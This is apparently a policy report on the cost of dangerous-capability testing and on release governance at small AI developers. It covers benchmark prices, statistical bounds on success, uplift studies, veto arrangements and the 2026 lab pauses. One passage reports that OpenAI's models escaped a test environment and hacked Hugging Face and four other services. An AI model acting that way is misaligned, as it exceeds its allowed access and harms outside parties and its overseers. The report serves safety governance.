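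Most such models serve ordinary research, and predicting protein shapes well doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. The concern is the few that could help an expert design a more harmful pathogen. Their makers rarely have a safety team, and publishing the weights is normal in the field, so the decision to publish may be the only point at which anyone considers misuse.

Some developers act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They did so to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. The method appeals to small laboratories because it doesn't require staff to monitor the model after release.

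Filtering training data is harder to get round than most safeguards on open weights, but Righetti and colleagues found that people can still undo it once a biological model's weights are public. They think the actual risk from Evo 2 is probably low because other public models already outperform it. The marginal-risk premise therefore seems to hold for Evo 2, but it would not hold for a future model that was the best in its field and relied on data filtering for protection.

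For powerful models of that kind, Righetti and colleagues recommend limiting access to verified users. A laboratory could then withdraw access later, but it would have to run a server and check identities for as long as people used the model, which is difficult on a three-year research grant. They also want governments to require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders, and to control access to the most dangerous new datasets. Those measures would still work if a laboratory had misjudged its model.

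At a minimum, they say, developers should run biosecurity tests before publishing weights. More than 100 researchers have endorsed that commitment, but developers ran such tests in fewer than 2.5% of model releases. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 are among the exceptions. The share of models with any safeguard could be higher or lower, because a laboratory can filter its data without testing the resulting model, or test a model and add no protection. Many of the untested models may have had no plausible harmful use. But because developers test so few models before release, they can't tell which ones needed a gate.

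## What testing costs, and what a small team can learn from it

Cost explains only part of why developers test so little. A small developer can run a published benchmark on its own language model for a few dollars. Writing a new biology test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers costs millions.

### From one dollar to two million

The cheapest tests are ones that somebody else has already written. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a free collection of more than 70 tests, which AISI built with two partners. The paper gives estimated costs for running three of them at April 2025 prices. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost $0.57 on the open-weight Llama 3.2 90B and $81.27 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The hardest level of GAIA, which tests AI assistants,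 cost $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1 and $1,265.02 on GPT-4.5.

Agent tests cost more than plain questions because the model works through many steps and processes a growing amount of text. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one run of the whole GAIA benchmark at between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and its supporting software. Paying more didn't reliably produce a better result. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A team that copied the most expensive set-up could still underestimate its model's capabilities.

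For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent test runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is one of the largest public bills for agent tests, but it comes to less than $2 a run, or roughly $4,400 per model. However, they ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

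Testing costs far more when the test has to be developed first. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, puts a new benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered uplift study at millions. The largest such study cost $1.9 million, according to an organiser's account published by METR. The same account estimates the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, at $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. The LAB-Bench figure is well above SecureBio's range and exceeds the cost of the uplift study, so a new benchmark isn't always cheaper than an uplift study. A developer could also pay outsiders to check its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a very uncertain estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic audit of a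 frontier developer.

| Test | What the price covers | Price | Prices as of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | One run on one model | $0.57 to $81 | April 2025 | Abbas and colleagues |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | One run on one model | $1.57 to $197 | April 2025 | Abbas and colleagues |
| GAIA, hardest level | One run on one model | $9 to $1,265 | April 2025 | Abbas and colleagues |
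| GAIA, all levels | One run of one agent | $8 to $2,829 | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | Computing time for one pass | $140 to $840 | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench (repeating published AI research) | One run of one agent | About $9,500 | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | 2026 | Kapoor and colleagues |
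| New biology benchmark | Writing it | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2026 | SecureBio |
| Laboratory uplift trial | 153 people for eight weeks | $1.9 million | 2025 | METR |

Most of the high prices for running tests come from frontier models, and a small developer's own model should cost much less to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of three to eighteen. At the slower rate of decline, a score that cost $1,000 to reach would cost $40 two years later. Prices for the weakest models fell more slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

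Even inexpensive tests can become expensive if a developer runs them too often. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each of its 16 Pythia models during training, and researchers noted that testing so many versions can cost more than training the models. A developer can avoid this by testing only the versions it might release, or by using fewer questions. Hugging Face cites one project that cut MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. That is accurate enough for a model 20 points below its threshold, but not for one only 1 point below. Developers can't yet shorten agent tests nearly as much, and the best method so far cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

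### The people who run the tests

Running free test code still takes an engineer's time. Volunteers who add a benchmark to the collection that Abbas and colleagues maintain get five weeks, and must investigate any score that differs from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because the people who publish benchmarks often leave out the exact settings. A small developer comparing its score with a published one has the same problem, and may have only one engineer to solve it.

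Elicitation takes more skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on current practice from the frontier developers' industry body, advises testers to work closely with the engineers who trained the model. At a thirty-person company, those engineers may also be the people waiting to release the model.

A team can't try every technique, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Zhang, whose scheme for describing attackers came up earlier, proposes matching the effort to the attacker's skill and recording that decision before testing. For an unskilled attacker, testers might try only prompts that get round refusals. For an expert, they would also fine-tune the model, optimise the prompts systematically and build supporting software. Testers could give the model hints on steps the attacker already knows how to do, so that those steps don't cause it to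 fail the whole task. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights should assume that at least one skilled team will fine-tune them.

Engineers also need specialists to tell them which skills matter. If a model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, a specialist has to judge whether the other 60% include a step that would stop a real attempt. A small company can hire a biologist for a few days, but it may not be able to get the most realistic tests. SecureBio explains that the more closely a test matches a real threat, the stronger the case for keeping its questions private. A small company may have no secure way to store those questions and no staff cleared to see classified material.

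These shortages affect large projects too. According to METR's account of the laboratory trial, the main obstacle to running more trials is finding skilled people, especially good operations staff, rather than money. The trial took four people more than a year, including the time needed to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 participants. A thirty-person developer that found the $1.9 million would still have to assign more than a tenth of its staff to the trial, and few of its employees would know how to run a laboratory study.

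The trial was also too slow for most release schedules. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The account therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using the results to check the cheaper tests. This only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, so it doesn't suit open-weight models. Cheaper tests fit the schedule more easily. The Frontier Model Forum says that benchmark comparisons take days and are often sufficient for models below the frontier, while deeper tests take a few days to a couple of weeks.

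### What a pass proves

A model that never completes a dangerous task during testing may still be able to do it sometimes. Suppose it has the same chance, p, of succeeding on every attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
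|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Kimi K3 completed government testers' simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a team that could afford only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success.

Whether a 3% bound is reassuring depends on how easily an attacker can try again. If a model succeeded 3% of the time, 100 attempts would give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. In hacking, where a program can check automatically whether an exploit works, making 100 attempts may be quick and easy. In a laboratory, each attempt can take weeks and use up materials, so a 3% success rate is a much bigger obstacle.

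The calculation also covers only the task the team tested. If the model fails one hacking exercise a hundred times, the team can put a tight bound on its success rate at that exercise but learns little about the next one. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to test the model on many different tasks a few times each, then repeat the ones where it came close. The team can stop repeating a task after one verified success, which shows that the model can do it.

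Deployers have the opposite problem, because their product has to work every time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark where an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

A small team trying to show that its model is weaker than one already tested can get a more precise result by comparing the two models question by question. Abbas and colleagues recommend this because some questions are hard for every model, and pairing the answers removes that source of noise. Suppose a reference model gets 60% of 200 questions right and the developer's model gets 50%. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a gap of 10 points, plus or minus about 10, which barely shows a difference. Now suppose the models differ on only 30 questions, with the reference model right on 25 of them and the developer's model right on 5. The gap is still 10 points, but the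 margin of error shrinks to about 5. This requires no extra testing if the developer has the reference model's individual answers, but benchmark results often appear only as an overall score.

### Why a small computing budget hides ability

All these bounds hold only if the model had enough computing time to finish the task. A team on a tight budget will be tempted to cut each attempt short, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this can give misleading results. AISI gave models different limits on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

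A low token limit affects the longest tasks most, because a model needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. At an 80% success rate, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. A company whose threshold was a full working day of expert hacking could therefore have placed the same model above or below it by choosing a different token limit.

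Larger token limits don't help on every task. They help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual limit. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A small developer's model may stop improving before it reaches 50 million tokens, but the developer has to run tests to find out.

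A small team can check whether a model's score is still rising with its token budget by running a sample of tasks at several budgets. If the model solves 8 of 40 tasks with 1 million tokens each, and 9 with either 10 million or 50 million, a larger budget probably won't raise the score much. If it solves 8, then 12, then 16, its score is still rising at the highest budget, and the team has found only a lower bound on its ability. AISI is working on ways to predict a model's high-budget results from cheaper runs. Small developers would benefit from this more than frontier labs, which can afford the expensive runs.

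Even the expensive runs can cost fairly little with a small model. Thirty million input tokens would cost $450 at the price Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1, and $3 at Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures are rough, because output tokens cost several times as much with both models and discounts for repeated text reduce the bill.

### Two studies of novices, with opposite impressions

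In two uplift studies published in February 2026, novices had access to similar frontier models from mid-2025, but one study took place in a laboratory and the other on computers.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants had no instructions and had to work out which materials to use.

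The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or increased it more than two and a half times. They had not planned this analysis beforehand, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

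The trial had trouble detecting an effect because the tasks were so hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in the internet group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

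The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression. In it, 57 novices answered biology questions and worked on programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

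There are some reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and some participants had tested language models before. AI made no clear difference in one long virology task, where the researchers had given every participant the key paper. The models also often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using them well.

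Both results can be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors. A high score on a biology benchmark is therefore a warning that a model may be dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. A low score is more informative if the model was properly elicited, because a model that doesn't know the answers is less able to help a novice.

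A small developer can't treat the laboratory trial as proof that weaker models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since people will get better at using models and will build tools around them. The trial tested novices, so it also provides little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

The trial also would not have settled every threshold decision. Suppose a company's gate required stronger safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chance of success at a typical task. The best estimate, 1.42, is below that threshold, but the interval includes it. A rule that requires stronger safeguards unless tests rule out a doubling would make the company add them, while a rule that requires them only when tests demonstrate a doubling would let it release the model without them. The company has to choose between these rules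 before it sees the result, and can do so at no cost.

### A year of testing for thirty people

The invented company from earlier, which has thirty staff and trains its own general model, could build a reasonable testing programme for about $400,000 a year. The budget below assumes that the company makes four releases a year and that its own model costs $0.50 per million tokens to run. The salaries, fees and amounts of testing are also invented.

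| Item | What it covers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | 10 benchmarks, 5 runs each per release, $5 a run | $1,000 |
| Agent tests | 40 tasks, 10 attempts each per release, 10 million tokens an attempt | $8,000 |
| Agent tests with a high token limit | The 10 hardest tasks, 10 attempts each, 50 million tokens an attempt, twice a year | $5,000 |
| A test copy trained to misbehave | 500 hours of computing per release, at $2.50 an hour | $5,000 |
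| Test engineers | One full-time and one half-time | $300,000 |
| Outside experts in biology and security | 40 days at $1,500 | $60,000 |
| Reserve | Repeated tests and surprises | $21,000 |
| **Total** | | **$400,000** |

Computing accounts for less than 5% of the total. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million tokens, the agent tests alone would cost $390,000 instead of $13,000, nearly doubling the budget. A smaller model doesn't reduce the salary bill, so a three-person university group could probably afford the computing but not the engineers.

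The company's payroll might be $6 million. Testing would cost the equivalent of about 7% of that, and a laboratory trial almost a third. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, gives a useful rule for choosing between tests. A test is necessary only if no other test assesses the risk at least as well with less burden, counting the cost of developing and running it. If the company's model can't answer basic laboratory questions even after serious elicitation, the company has little reason to pay for a trial.

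Suppose the model fails all ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks. The company should count this as 40 tasks with no successes, rather than as 400 independent tests that show a success rate below 1%, because attempts at the same task have a lot in common. If the tasks are a fair sample, the company can be 95% confident that its model would solve fewer than about 7% of similar tasks, given the same number of attempts and the same token limit.

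Together with low benchmark scores, that would let the company conclude that the model is clearly weaker than the reference models on the skills tested, and that the latest round of training hasn't given it an obvious new ability to attack computer systems. The company could also conclude that an attacker with modest skills and a similar computing budget would probably get little help from the model with tasks like those in the test.

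Tests on this budget can't show what a well-funded group could do with months of fine-tuning, whether the model could finish a hacking task that takes a person several weeks, or how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Users could also discover techniques after the release that make the results out of date, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvement or giving results an expiry date.

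If the model starts to score near expert level on the biology questions, the company will have reached the limit of what it can learn on this budget. It could then treat the model as dangerous without proving that it is, and spend the money on safeguards instead of a trial. This is sensible for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can relax the restrictions if better evidence arrives. A company that wants to publish its weights would have to hold the model back, or release it without knowing how much it would help someone do harm.

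## Who can say no, and whether the organisation can afford the delay

To hold a model back, a company needs enough money to wait and someone with the power to stop the release. The largest labs have written down who decides, and their pauses in 2026 give some idea of what waiting costs. There is much less evidence from small firms, although Anthropic had only about 50 people when it first kept a model from the public.

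### How three frontier labs assign the decision

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or a person they designate | The board, which may reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust, whose approval is sometimes necessary |
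| Google DeepMind | Testing teams | One of several councils | Unclear to outsiders |

OpenAI's chief executive controls both the release decision and the group that advises on it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without it. The group cannot "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by asking for more tests. The board may reverse the leadership's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano as a board member. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and is well able to question those reports.

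These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since promised to rewrite them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The group's influence also depends on who prepares its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

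Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, a member of staff, approves decisions to develop or deploy models and checks major contracts against the policy. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the two or for replacing the officer. The two normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after approving a risk report.

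The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for it. This requirement would matter much more at a smaller company, because a developer behind the frontier will usually justify a release by pointing to stronger models already available. Its board would therefore have to approve almost every release.

Google DeepMind spreads the decision among committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council may review the company's response when a model reaches an early-warning score. A governance body must also approve the safety case before a model that has reached a dangerous capability level goes on general release. It is unclear whether any of these bodies could overrule the executives.

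Some employees doubt that such arrangements would hold under pressure. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety.

### When the founder fills every role

In a small firm, one person may set the release date, judge the tests and answer to investors. For example, a founder might have promised to deliver a new model to a customer in May. In April the model scores 42% on a coding benchmark, and the firm's rule requires further tests for any score above 40%. The founder wonders whether some of the benchmark questions leaked into the training data, and whether the threshold is out of date.

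Both are reasonable questions, but the founder asks them only because the score is inconvenient. If the model had scored 38%, probably nobody would have asked whether poor elicitation had made it look weaker than it was.

Staff at a small firm are in a poor position to object to a release. The engineer who ran the tests reports to the founder and may own shares whose value depends on the launch. Anthropic lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously, but a firm with two test engineers can't offer much anonymity.

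Concentrated power can also favour caution. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and had just finished training the first Claude. Amodei decided not to release it and continued internal safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

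Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a small developer can hold back a valuable model. It doesn't show that a gate works at a small developer. Anthropic had no written policy until 2023, so the delay depended on the judgement of a founder who was unusually worried about AI. We also know about the decision because Anthropic survived and became famous. A start-up that waited three months and then went bankrupt would be less likely to be written about.

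Amodei faced the conflict with investors more directly in February 2025. His safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, as he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch by almost a week for tests, which showed the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's account, quotes him as calling the decision "painful". A small firm's founder may raise money every year or two, and investors will often want to see the new model before they invest.

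A small firm has some advantages. Five people can cancel a launch in an afternoon, without reorganising departments or justifying the decision to public shareholders. A firm that has not yet sold anything also has no existing income to lose. But having few commitments doesn't help much if the firm can't afford to break one of them. If one customer provides half of a start-up's revenue and its contract sets a delivery date, that customer may have more influence over the release than anyone on the staff.

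### Three ways to give someone else a say

**A board member's veto** lets someone whose job doesn't depend on the founder block a release. The veto has to be in the firm's articles or shareholder agreement, because a founder with most of the votes could otherwise remove the director. The test engineer should send results straight to the director, who needs enough technical knowledge to understand them.

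The director also shouldn't profit much from an early launch, so a fixed fee is better than shares. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic was applying this idea to its whole board, by handing control of it to experts whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. An investor's representative would be a weaker choice for a small firm, though some investors may fear a scandal more than a delay.

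The veto should also work when the director is busy or nobody calls a meeting. Under OpenAI's new monitoring, the company halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A small firm could similarly release nothing until the director agrees in writing.

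**A written rule with public notice** costs very little. It needs a threshold, a description of the tests, a named decision-maker and protection against last-minute changes. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. METR's draft for smaller developers requires two weeks' notice of a change. A stricter firm could apply a new threshold only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change.

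Public notice works only if people read it. Journalists compare versions of Anthropic's policy, but they are unlikely to do the same for a start-up. A start-up could instead write the rule into its contracts with a few large customers, giving them a legal right to object if the firm ignored it.

An outside sign-off needs an expert with access to the model, a fee that doesn't depend on the answer, and a contract that lets the expert withhold approval. Anthropic's conditions for external reviewers are a useful example of how to protect independence. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. But these reviewers comment on risk reports, usually within 30 days, and cannot block a release.

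There is an argument for not letting the outside expert block a release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the view that risk reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block anything. The same could be true at a small firm, because staff who know that one bad result will stop the launch have a reason to leave it out. The contract should therefore let the expert see the raw test results as well as the firm's summary.

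For a firm of thirty people, the director's veto is probably the most useful of these, provided the written rule specifies what the director should check. An outside expert could then help in the few cases where neither the founder nor the director understands the evidence.

### How aviation rules treat a one-person operator

Some organisations are too small to separate roles internally, a problem American aviation regulators have had to deal with. Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines and certain other companies to run a safety management system. The company must look for hazards before it introduces or changes a system, assess the risks, put controls in place, and check afterwards that they work. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended these rules to charter and air-tour operators, some of which consist of a single pilot.

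The rules require an "accountable executive" who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and remains responsible for safety. A small firm's founder would fit this description, and the rules don't require an independent safety officer who can overrule the founder.

If one pilot does all the work that affects safety, the FAA removes duties that make sense only with other people, such as a confidential reporting system for employees. The pilot must still analyse hazards, control the risks and keep records. A one-person AI developer could similarly do without a committee but still write down a threshold, test the model and record the reasons for releasing it.

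The comparison fails on who can say no. Inspectors can examine the pilot's records, and the FAA can suspend the operator's permission to fly. A small AI developer normally has no such regulator, so nothing would replace its internal checks if it removed them. A charter pilot also flies an aircraft that someone else designed and the FAA certified, which makes the operator more like a deployer than a model developer. Existing charter and tour operators have until May 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet on how well the reduced system works.

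### A promise that didn't survive competition

Without a regulator, a company can withdraw its own rule. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and would delay the models if necessary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one lab paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

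The current policy commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. In the other, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has to match them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

thezvi objected that the old safety levels were supposed to tie Anthropic's hands, so that it would have to keep an expensive promise or admit to breaking it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Anthropic's reasoning and finds that more worrying, because a sincere commitment still failed once it became a disadvantage. Others see a longer decline. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according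 to itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it dropped the pledge, so a shortage of cash wasn't the reason. More money therefore wouldn't necessarily make a small firm's promise more reliable. But Anthropic's argument that a pause would let careless rivals set the pace is weaker for a developer well behind the frontier, which wasn't setting the pace anyway. Such a firm could still lose customers by pausing, so it has a commercial reason to abandon its rule but can't easily claim that doing so makes the world safer.

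A firm that wants an exception for competition could copy OpenAI's, which allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another frontier developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

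### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Anthropic still delayed several things after dropping the pledge. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, which quotes him, adds that an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. A company can therefore bear most of the commercial cost of restricting a model without getting all of the protection.

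In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release another, stronger model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A developer that keeps a model internal loses sales but can still learn from the model and use it in research.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

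Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It also put sensitive training on isolated computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller experiments continued and recovered some of the lost time. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the launch delays as costly. The company kept selling updated versions of its existing products.

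Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable, though work on safety and security may continue. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A small developer could copy the 14-day rule with little difficulty, but would gain little from it if its engineers already rely on a stronger model from a supplier.

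OpenAI's August pause came after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as another reason. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

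Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not continue work until their training runs met the new requirements. In September OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models after a security lapse, and dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some of the costs continue after a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to eWeek. Small firms can bear such costs more easily because they shrink with the amount of work. At that rate, a firm that spends $50,000 a month on monitored training would pay another $10,000 a month.

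### The same delays at a small firm

Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion from its stock market listing eleven days before the announcement. Suppose a small firm has $10 million in cash and spends $1 million a month. A six-week delay would use about $1.4 million, or 14% of its cash, before any lost sales. Anthropic would have to spend $8.1 billion a month, with no income, to use the same share of its listing proceeds in six weeks.

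| Length of delay | Comparable case | Small firm's spending | Share of its cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | $230,000 | 2% |
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's August training pause | $460,000 | 5% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's November training delay | $1.4 million | 14% |
| 4 months | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | $4 million | 40% |

If the new model would have earned $200,000 a month, a six-week delay would also cost about $280,000 in sales, bringing the total to nearly 17% of the firm's cash.

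The firm would have paid most of its salaries and rent anyway, but the delay leaves it less time to earn income or find new investment before the money runs out. Suppose the firm planned to launch after three months, collect three months of sales figures, and then spend four months raising money. The investment would arrive just as its cash ran out, at the end of the tenth month. A six-week delay would leave it unable to pay its staff for the six weeks before the investment arrived, although the delay used only 14% of its cash.

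The firm would then have a strong reason to explain away a bad test result. It could reduce that pressure by keeping $1.4 million in reserve, or by promising customers a date six weeks later than it expects to launch. During the pause, it could also keep selling its previous model and give the staff other work.

A firm may budget for tests but forget the cost of delaying a release if a model fails them. The thirty-person company with a testing budget of $400,000 a year had a payroll of $6 million. Salaries during a six-week delay would cost it about $690,000, well over its annual testing budget.

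Investors won't necessarily react badly to a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reported, though this doesn't show that investors approved. MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches. A private start-up also can't rely on the stock market to fund a delay.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

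Tech Trenches' main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November start date, won't see training begin in January, and can't decide when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule is similarly hard to verify, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and has not promised to publish a log of how it uses the new model.

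There is some independent evidence that Anthropic moved the date. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The disclosure doesn't show how much safer the company became. Embedded evaluators could check more of this.

A small private firm has no prospectus and attracts fewer reporters, so its pauses are even harder to verify. It could cheaply make them easier to verify by sending its rule and planned release date to its lawyer or auditor before the final tests, and the results afterwards. That would prove that the firm set the rule before it saw the results, but not that it tested the model well.

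### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI was much smaller when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, with roughly 100 staff and no commercial product. It at first considered the full model too dangerous to release, because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

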